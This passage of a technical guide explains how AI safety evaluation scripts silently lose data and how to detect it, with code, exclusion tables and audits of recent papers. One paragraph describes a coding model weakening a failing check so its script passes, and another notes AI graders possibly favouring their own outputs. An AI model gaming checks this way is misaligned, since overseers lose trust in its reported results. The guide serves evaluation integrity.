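Suppose that 40 of A's 400 responses were harmful, including 20 of the 36 that the grader refused to judge. A's actual rate of harmful responses is 10%, but the script leaves out those 36 and reports 20 ÷ 364, or 5.5%. If the other model has verdicts for all its responses and a rate of 8%, the script passes the check on the total but ranks the two models in the wrong order.

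A limit per model wouldn't always be enough. If the grader had refused only 18 of these responses, A would have lost 4.5% of its attempts and passed the check, even though 36% of its verdicts on biological weapons would be missing. Very small categories need a looser limit, because one lost attempt out of 15 exceeds 5%. The team could, for example, stop the script only if a category has lost more than 5% of its attempts and more than two attempts.

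Any fixed percentage is somewhat arbitrary. When two models have the same number of planned attempts, the worst-case bounds give a limit based on the comparison itself. The model with fewer harmful verdicts is certain to keep the lower rate on these requests if it has fewer unscored attempts than the difference between the two models' harmful verdict counts. In the original data, that difference was 16 and A had 48 unscored attempts, so the script should not have ranked the models.

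### Checks that pass when they should fail

A script can contain many assertions and still miss a loss. One common mistake is to take the expected count from data that the script has already filtered:

```python
df = df.dropna(subset=["verdict"])
expected = len(df)
merged = df.merge(categories, on="item", how="left")
assert len(merged) == expected
```

For models A and B, `expected` is 748. The assertion detects further losses in the join but not the first line's removal of 52 attempts.

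A related mistake makes a check true by definition. Third Bit recommends an assertion that the rows before cleaning equal the rows kept plus the rows dropped. This is a good check if the script counts the dropped rows at each step. If it instead calculates the dropped rows as the rows before minus the rows kept, the two sides are always equal.

A loop can also skip the model with the biggest problem:

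```python
for model, group in df.groupby("model"):
    assert len(group) == 400
```

If model B is missing from the table, a loop over the models in the table checks only model A and finishes without an error. The loop should go through the planned list of models instead.

An assertion also has no effect inside a block that catches every error:

```python
try:
    assert len(df) == 800
    df = add_categories(df)
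except Exception:
    pass
```

A failed assertion in Python raises an exception, so this code discards it and continues. Inspect Evals advises developers to let errors stop the program unless they have a clear reason to handle them. Wu found the same problem in a program that summarised the results of other checks. The program counted failed checks but not crashed ones, so it could report that every condition held even when some checks had never finished.

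Python can also switch assertions off. According to Python's *Command line and environment*, the `-O` option, meant to optimise a program, removes all `assert` statements. The environment variable `PYTHONOPTIMIZE` has the same effect, and someone running the script may not know that it is set. The script for models A and B therefore raises a `ValueError` through its own `require` function. Setting `PANDERA_VALIDATION_ENABLED=False` similarly makes every call to pandera's `validate` skip its checks, according to pandera's *Configuration*.

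Finally, a coding model may weaken a check that stops its script. If `len(df) == 800` fails, the model can change it to `len(df) >= 700`, which passes with 748 rows, or to `len(df) > 0`, which passes with one. We don't know how often coding models do this. The team can reduce the risk by keeping the plan and the checks in a separate file that the model isn't allowed to edit. People and models can also write a weak comparison from the start. In Wu's system, a tool for installing scheduled jobs compared two counts with `<` instead of testing whether they were equal, and it reported success after the computer had rejected the installation.

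### Testing the checks with planted faults

The most reliable way to find a weak check is to damage a copy of the data and see whether the script stops. Wu calls this sabotage validation. In Wu's system, 67 checks passed for months without testing anything, because the program looked for their code in the wrong field and ran an empty string instead. Nobody noticed until someone deliberately broke a condition and the new check for it still passed.

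These tests use the `check_attempts` function from the script above:

```python
def must_stop(table, fault):
    try:
        check_attempts(table)
    except ValueError as error:
        print(f"{fault}: {error}")
    else:
        raise RuntimeError(f"Not detected: {fault}")

check_attempts(df)                          # the undamaged table must pass

must_stop(df.iloc[1:], "deleted row")

damaged = df.copy()
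damaged.loc[damaged.index[0], "verdict"] = "harmfull"
must_stop(damaged, "corrupted verdict")

must_stop(pd.concat([df, df.iloc[[0]]]), "duplicated key")

must_stop(pd.concat([df.iloc[1:], df.iloc[[1]]]), "deletion hidden by a duplicate")
```

The first, third and fourth faults should produce a message about missing or repeated keys, and the misspelt verdict should produce one about an attempt with neither a verdict nor a known reason. In the last test, the table still has 800 rows, so a script that checked only the total would miss the fault.

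The undamaged table has to pass the checks first. If it doesn't, every damaged copy will also stop the script, and the tests will appear to succeed without showing whether the checks catch the planted faults. The limit on unscored attempts is outside `check_attempts` because model A's 48 unscored attempts would otherwise trigger it on every table, including the undamaged one. The analyst should also read the messages to confirm that the intended check stopped the script.

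These tests work best on a copy of the real data. Some tests in Wu's system passed because their invented input contained the same wrong assumption as the code. For example, one test put its files in the folders where the program expected them, but the live system kept them elsewhere.

### What row counts cannot catch

None of these checks would catch a parser that records "not harmful" as "harmful", a script that pairs verdicts with the wrong items, or an attack that never reached the model. Finding these errors requires reading some of the responses or running the script on artificial data with a known answer. Third Bit recommends using artificial data and making it realistically messy.

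Checks also cover only the kinds of failure that somebody has thought of. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and concluded that the system's general checks in place before each one would not have fully prevented it. In 12 cases, nobody had considered that type of problem. In 13 of the 15 cases, the checks Wu added afterwards would block at least half of the failures of the same class. This is one developer's assessment of one system, and it leaves out problems that ordinary tests caught early. It suggests that teams should add a check, and a planted fault to test it, each time they discover a new way of losing data.

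### An instruction for a coding model

Asking a model to look for problems before it starts seems to work better than asking it to review its work afterwards. In *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, Chen and Arifuzzaman gave models data-preparation tasks with hidden hazards, such as sources that are easy to drop and data that cover only part of what the user asked for. When a fixed procedure made Claude Haiku 4.5 plan for such hazards first, it mentioned about 90% of them, up from 74%. They attribute only about 6% of the overall improvement to the step in which the model criticised its own work and tried again. The scorer looked for keywords, so the model may have mentioned some hazards without handling them correctly.

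The instruction below therefore begins with the plan. It mostly tells the model what to do, because the clinical study suggested that models follow such instructions more reliably than instructions to leave something out.

> Before writing any code, list each step where this analysis could lose or duplicate attempts. Build the expected keys only from the models, items and repetitions in `plan.json`. Keep one row for every planned attempt, with either a verdict or a reason why there is none. Print the number of rows per model before and after every step. For each join, declare the expected relationship and list the unmatched keys on both sides. Raise an error, without using `assert`, if a key is missing, repeated or unplanned, if the outcomes don't add up to the planned attempts, or if unscored attempts exceed the limit in `plan.json` for any model or category. If a check fails, stop, show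 me the message, and don't change the checks or the plan until I reply. Test the checks on copies of the data with one row deleted, one verdict corrupted and one key duplicated. Show me the results, then report each rate with its count, its denominator and the number of attempts planned.

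## Checking a finished analysis and reporting exclusions

Many people who rely on an evaluation score did not write the script that produced it. They may receive only a percentage, or a percentage with the script and a folder of logs. Assertions help them only if the script includes some. Even without assertions, a reader can find most lost data if somebody kept the logs.

### Signs of loss in the published numbers

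A percentage may be impossible for the stated denominator. Suppose the team reports a harmful-response rate of 15.15% for model B and says that it sent 400 requests. The nearest possible rates are 60 ÷ 400 = 15.00% and 61 ÷ 400 = 15.25%, so 15.15% is impossible with 400 responses. Both 60 ÷ 396 and 5 ÷ 33 round to 15.15%, so the check can show that a denominator is wrong but not which one is right. Nick Brown and James Heathers developed a similar check, the GRIM test, for averages in psychology papers.

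The check misses many losses. Model A lost far more attempts than B, but its 12.5% passes because 50 ÷ 400 is also 12.5%. The percentage also needs enough decimal places, because a denominator of 1,000 or more can produce any percentage rounded to one decimal place.

Denominators that differ between models are another sign of data loss. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI, the evaluation organisation METR and others, advises analysts to check that every combination of model and evaluation has the same number of samples. Its worked example contains 1,247 transcripts from four models. A reader can quickly see that the models can't all have the same number, because 1,247 isn't divisible by four. A filter for completed transcripts may have removed some, or the figure may be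 only an illustration.

Category counts that don't add up to the total also point to lost rows. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) found that the data file for *GYROval*, their test of the cultural values that models express, contained four spellings of the test's two scale names, for example with and without a full stop after "vs". A script that selected only the more common spelling of each name would keep 181 of the 225 rows, 93 for one scale and 88 for the other.

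### From the planned number to the lost records

A reader who has the script and logs can look for lost data, starting by finding the planned number of attempts. If nobody saved the evaluation plan, the reader can sometimes work out this number from the test's design. For example, GYROval combines seven topics, four decision roles and eight aspects of values, so it should have 224 items, but its file has 225 rows. Didenko and colleagues traced the extra row to a duplicate and left it out of their main analysis.

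The reader then compares the plan with the denominators behind the reported rates. The original script for models A and B prints only the rates, but one changed line also shows the counts:

```python
print(df.groupby("model")["harmful"].agg(["sum", "count"]))
```

This gives 44 harmful verdicts out of 352 for A and 60 out of 396 for B, where the plan says 400 for each.

To find where the numbers part, the reader counts distinct attempts per model in the logs, in the loaded table and after each line that filters, groups or merges. In a long script, it is faster to check a point halfway through and then search only the half that contains the loss. Here the log and the loaded table both have 400 attempts per model, and the counts fall at `dropna`. These lines recover the rows that it removed:

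```python
table = pd.DataFrame(attempts)
kept = table.dropna(subset=["harmful"])
lost = table.loc[table.index.difference(kept.index)]
print(lost.groupby("model").size())
```

The line that removes a row often isn't the cause of the problem. `dropna` deleted A's 48 attempts because an unreliable API and a failing grader had left them without verdicts. Finding the cause therefore requires looking at the lost records, and the total of 52 is small enough to read them all.

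If thousands of records were lost, a random sample shows which causes are common but can miss rare ones. If 20 randomly chosen records all turn out to be API errors, up to about 14% of the lost records could still have another cause, at 95% confidence. Dubois and colleagues suggest also deliberately choosing some transcripts, such as very long ones, ones that hit a token limit, and ones from rare but important categories. These help find causes but don't belong in an estimate of how common each cause is.

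Searching the records for keywords is quicker but less reliable. When Dubois and colleagues searched an agent's transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", they found a few refusals but missed others that used different words.

The last step is to recompute the score twice, counting every unscored attempt first as harmless and then as harmful. Model A has the lower rate when they count as harmless and the higher rate when they count as harmful, so the claim that A is safer is unsupported until somebody grades the missing cases. If the logs no longer exist, the reader can't finish this check, and the comparison remains unverified.

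### An exclusion table for models A and B

An exclusion table starts from the planned attempts and shows how many the analysis lost at each step and why. The table below covers the original analysis and the version after a person graded the 40 responses with unreadable verdicts:

| | A, original | B, original | A, after hand grading | B, after hand grading |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Attempts planned | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
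| Lost to API errors | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Lost to unreadable grader output | 36 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Attempts with a verdict | 352 | 396 | 388 | 400 |
| Harmful verdicts | 44 | 60 | 71 | 63 |
| Harmful-response rate | 12.5% | 15.2% | 18.3% | 15.8% |
| Worst-case bounds | 11.0–23.0% | 15.0–16.0% | 17.8–20.8% | 15.8% |

People often copy a score without the table beneath it, so the sentence that reports the score should contain the main facts:

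> Model A gave a harmful response in 71 of 388 scored attempts (18.3%) and model B in 63 of 400 (15.8%). We planned 400 attempts per model but lost 12 of model A's to API errors. We graded 40 responses by hand because the grader's output was unreadable.

If the team had no time for hand grading, an honest sentence would be less flattering:

> Model A gave a harmful response in 44 of 352 scored attempts (12.5%) and model B in 60 of 396 (15.2%). However, 48 of A's 400 planned attempts and 4 of B's 400 have no verdict, and these missing verdicts could reverse the ranking.

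Under the CONSORT guidelines, which many medical journals require authors to follow, a clinical trial report should include a flow diagram that shows how many people the researchers assessed, assigned to each treatment, lost during the trial and included in the analysis, with reasons for losses and exclusions. The diagram gives separate numbers for each treatment group, as the exclusion table does for each model. Trial researchers often can't recover the outcome of a patient who has left, but a team can recover verdicts by grading saved responses by hand. If it does, it should also report how many it recovered that way.

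López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, published an exclusion table for a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as questions about shooting in a video game. They generated 12,175 prompts, then removed 157 that a checking model judged harmful and another 63 because the model under training did not give a suitable answer, leaving 11,955. They list the losses for each of 18 prompt types. The overall loss was 1.8%, but for journalistic or satirical prompts it was 6.3% (6 of 95).

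### How recent papers report exclusions

A disclosure of exclusions can take just two sentences. *GPT-4.1*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, reports a score of 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a test with 500 real software problems. OpenAI left out 23 problems because their solutions could not run on its infrastructure, and says the score would be 52.1% if they counted as failures. This gives the reader the denominator (477), the reason for the exclusions and the effect of a stricter rule. If the model had solved all 23, the score would have been 56.7%.

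The 54.6% score is impossible for one attempt at each of 477 problems, because 260 successes give 54.5% and 261 give 54.7%. OpenAI may have averaged several runs, which would explain the figure without any further data loss. An impossible percentage doesn't prove there was an error, but it is a reason to ask how a score was calculated.

Other evaluators left out different numbers of problems. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI used 477 problems for GPT-5, Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 but later used all 500, and Epoch AI itself used 484. Anyone comparing these scores would have to use only the problems that every evaluator ran.

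The benchmark has since lost most of its value for comparing leading models. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page listed a top score of 97% on September 1, 2026, and Vals AI no longer tests new models on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 problems (27.6% of the benchmark), chosen from those that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. Those problems stayed in the denominator, so an exclusion table would not have listed them.

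Didenko and colleagues reported their exclusions and also tested whether they mattered. They gave 225 items to 20 models, with 30 tries per item for 17 models and 50 for the other three, for a total of 148,500 answers in English. Of these, 2,658 (1.8%) were unusable, mostly because they were blank or unreadable. They excluded these answers, then repeated the analysis with each gap filled by the model's most common answer to the same item. They also varied how they averaged the answers, whether they kept the duplicate row, and whether they dropped items with fewer than five usable tries.

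The 48 specifications seem to be eight versions of each of six results. The results measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the ranking of models holds up when the topic or decision role changes. Filling the gaps changed the results by at most 0.0051, and the eight versions of each result differed by at most 0.025. This is good evidence that the main conclusions don't depend on these choices.

However, the test with filled gaps left out some of the most systematic losses. In 38 cases, a model gave no usable answer in any of its 30 tries at an item, so the researchers had no most common answer to fill in. These cases account for 1,140 of the 2,658 unusable answers, leaving 1,518 that could be filled. All 38 came from four of the 20 models. Worst-case bounds don't need an observed answer, so they would have covered these cases.

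López-Ávila and colleagues found a larger gap when they audited their own results. They had trained many versions of a model to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering ordinary political questions. They wanted each version's average refusal rate on three broader safety tests, but 112 score files were missing for WildJailbreak and 109 each for HarmBench and StrongREJECT.

The script used by López-Ávila and colleagues averages whichever scores are present. If a model version refuses 90% of the requests in HarmBench, 96% in StrongREJECT and 60% in WildJailbreak, its average is 82%, but without the WildJailbreak file the script would report 93%. To avoid comparing averages taken over different benchmarks, they show results that depend on this average only where the required scores exist. Their main safety results use a different measure. They also disclose that a summary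 of three training recipes over 12 stages uses 35 scores instead of 36, because one is missing.

The study also shows that a complete count doesn't rule out lost data. A table lists the rows in each test next to the number scored, and for the main political test both are 6,000. But the evaluation script recorded a non-refusal whenever it couldn't find the expected text in the judge's output. It did not log these parse failures, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't recover them. There were probably few, because the researchers did log parse failures when they built their training data with the same judge, and they found only one among 40,293 responses.

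### When another model reviews the analysis

A reader who can't check every line may ask a language model to do it. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) tried this in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. Four models carried out 4,946 complete analyses of three datasets, each with a hypothesis to test. Their instructions assigned one of five "personas", ranging from one that doubted the hypothesis to one told to find support for it by any means. An AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then read the full transcript of each analysis, including the code and its output, and decided whether the analysis was valid.

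The auditor passed 3,303 analyses, or 67%. The table shows the percentage that it rejected:

| Persona | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 235B | Qwen3 Coder 480B | All models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sceptical | 21 | 8 | 13 | 31 | 21 |
| Neutral | 29 | 5 | 19 | 29 | 23 |
| Believes the hypothesis | 21 | 3 | 17 | 31 | 22 |
| Seeks confirmation | 39 | 41 | 33 | 82 | 53 |
| Strongly seeks confirmation | 32 | 48 | 57 | 84 | 57 |
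| All personas | 28 | 18 | 26 | 48 | 34 |

The overall 34% doesn't quite match the counts, which give 33.2%. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

Rejecting an analysis excludes its result from the evidence, so the reader needs to know about it. Suppose 50 of 100 analyses support a hypothesis, and an auditor rejects 40, including 30 of the supportive ones. Only 20 of the remaining 60, or 33%, now support the hypothesis. The auditor may have been right every time, but a reader who sees only the 33% can't tell how much the rejections changed it. The auditor also reads each analysis's conclusion, so the chance of rejection may depend on the result. A team that asks a model for ten scripts and keeps the seven that pass a review should report the other three and their results.

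Bertran and colleagues report results with and without the rejected analyses. Depending on the dataset, the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical persona and the most confirmation-seeking one. Excluding the rejected analyses narrowed the gap but did not close it. Passing the audit therefore doesn't show that an analysis is unaffected by its instructions, which is one reason the researchers want authors to publish their prompts.

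The auditor's judgement may also be unreliable. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the analysts and had the lowest rejection rate among them. It may have written better analyses, but Dubois and colleagues warn that graders sometimes favour their own outputs, and the study can't separate the two explanations. The auditor also missed some cases in which an analyst had confused the direction of an effect. These made up less than 1% of the analyses, and the researchers corrected them with a simple rule that compared the sign of the estimate with the hypothesis.

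The auditor's criteria cover whether a report states the number of observations but not whether that number matches the source data, so an analysis that lost rows could still score well. Someone who wants a model to look for silent data loss should give it the planned number of attempts and ask it to list every line that could remove any. A person can then run the script with a count after each of those lines, since the counts don't depend on the model's opinion.

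A model can also write a second script from the written plan, without seeing the first. Bertran and colleagues did something similar with a human team's published method for studying red cards in football, and the new estimates clustered around the original one. But agreement is weak evidence when one model writes both scripts, because it can make the same error in both. In the clinical study, the same boundary error removed 184 eyes in run after run.

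### Records that make a later check possible

Readers can't reconstruct dropped rows that a script didn't save. López-Ávila and colleagues can't say how many prompts were lost from the first version of their training data, which contains 32,405, because the script did not save the ones it dropped. The dropped rows they saved for a later version show that the usual method had discarded 8,009 of 40,293 prompts (19.9%) because the model did not produce an acceptable refusal. The researchers point out that these may have been the hardest prompts. They recovered most losses of this kind by retrying failed prompts with stronger instructions, which left only 79 without a refusal.

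Dutta and Moharir recommend saving a structured record of each calculation that lists the tables and columns, joins, filters, groupings and assumptions, the query that actually ran, and its link to the reported answer. A reader also needs the same snapshot of the data to repeat the calculation. For an evaluation, Dubois and colleagues would also record the context of the run, such as the model's settings, the token limit, the tools available to an agent and any error messages. The raw grader text should be kept in the same folder.

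This record is needed even when the answer is correct. Dutta and Moharir asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to write database queries for 100 questions, using three kinds of prompt. It answered only 20 to 24 questions correctly with each prompt, and between 46% and 59% of those correct answers came from queries that failed the researchers' checks, for example because a filter was missing. Such a query may give a wrong answer when the data change. The percentages are rough, since each is based on so few answers and the checker sometimes rejected valid queries that were written differently. Still, an auditor who only confirms that a number matches an expected value could approve a faulty script.

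These records can contain sensitive material, including harmful responses and personal data. Dutta and Moharir recommend access controls, limits on how long teams keep the records, and redaction where necessary. A team that can't publish its logs can still publish the exclusion table and the script.

### How much checking is worth the cost

Anyone can do the arithmetic checks in a few minutes by testing whether a percentage is possible, adding up the categories and comparing the denominators. Recomputing the score under other treatments is just as quick once the counts are known. Counting attempts after each step of a short script might take half an hour, or longer if the logs are in several formats.

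Reading responses takes longer. At three minutes each, the 40 responses with unreadable verdicts from models A and B would take two hours. That time is well spent because the worst-case bounds overlap, so the missing verdicts could determine which model looks safer. The same applies to GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Zhang's comparison of safety scores. When the bounds don't overlap, reading ten or twenty lost records is usually enough to find out what went wrong.

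When many attempts are unscored, a person can estimate their harm rate by grading a random sample. Suppose 2,800 of 40,000 attempts (7%) have no verdict. Grading them all would take 140 hours, but grading 100 chosen at random takes five. If 30 of those 100 are harmful, the harm rate among the unscored attempts is 30%, give or take about 9 percentage points. Since these attempts make up only 7% of the total, the uncertainty they add to the overall rate is 0.07 × 9, or about 0.6 points.

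A small loss can be worth reviewing in full if it is concentrated in a serious category. If the grader failed on 15 of 50 responses about biological weapons, the bounds for that category would be 30 percentage points apart, and an expert could read all 15 in under an hour.
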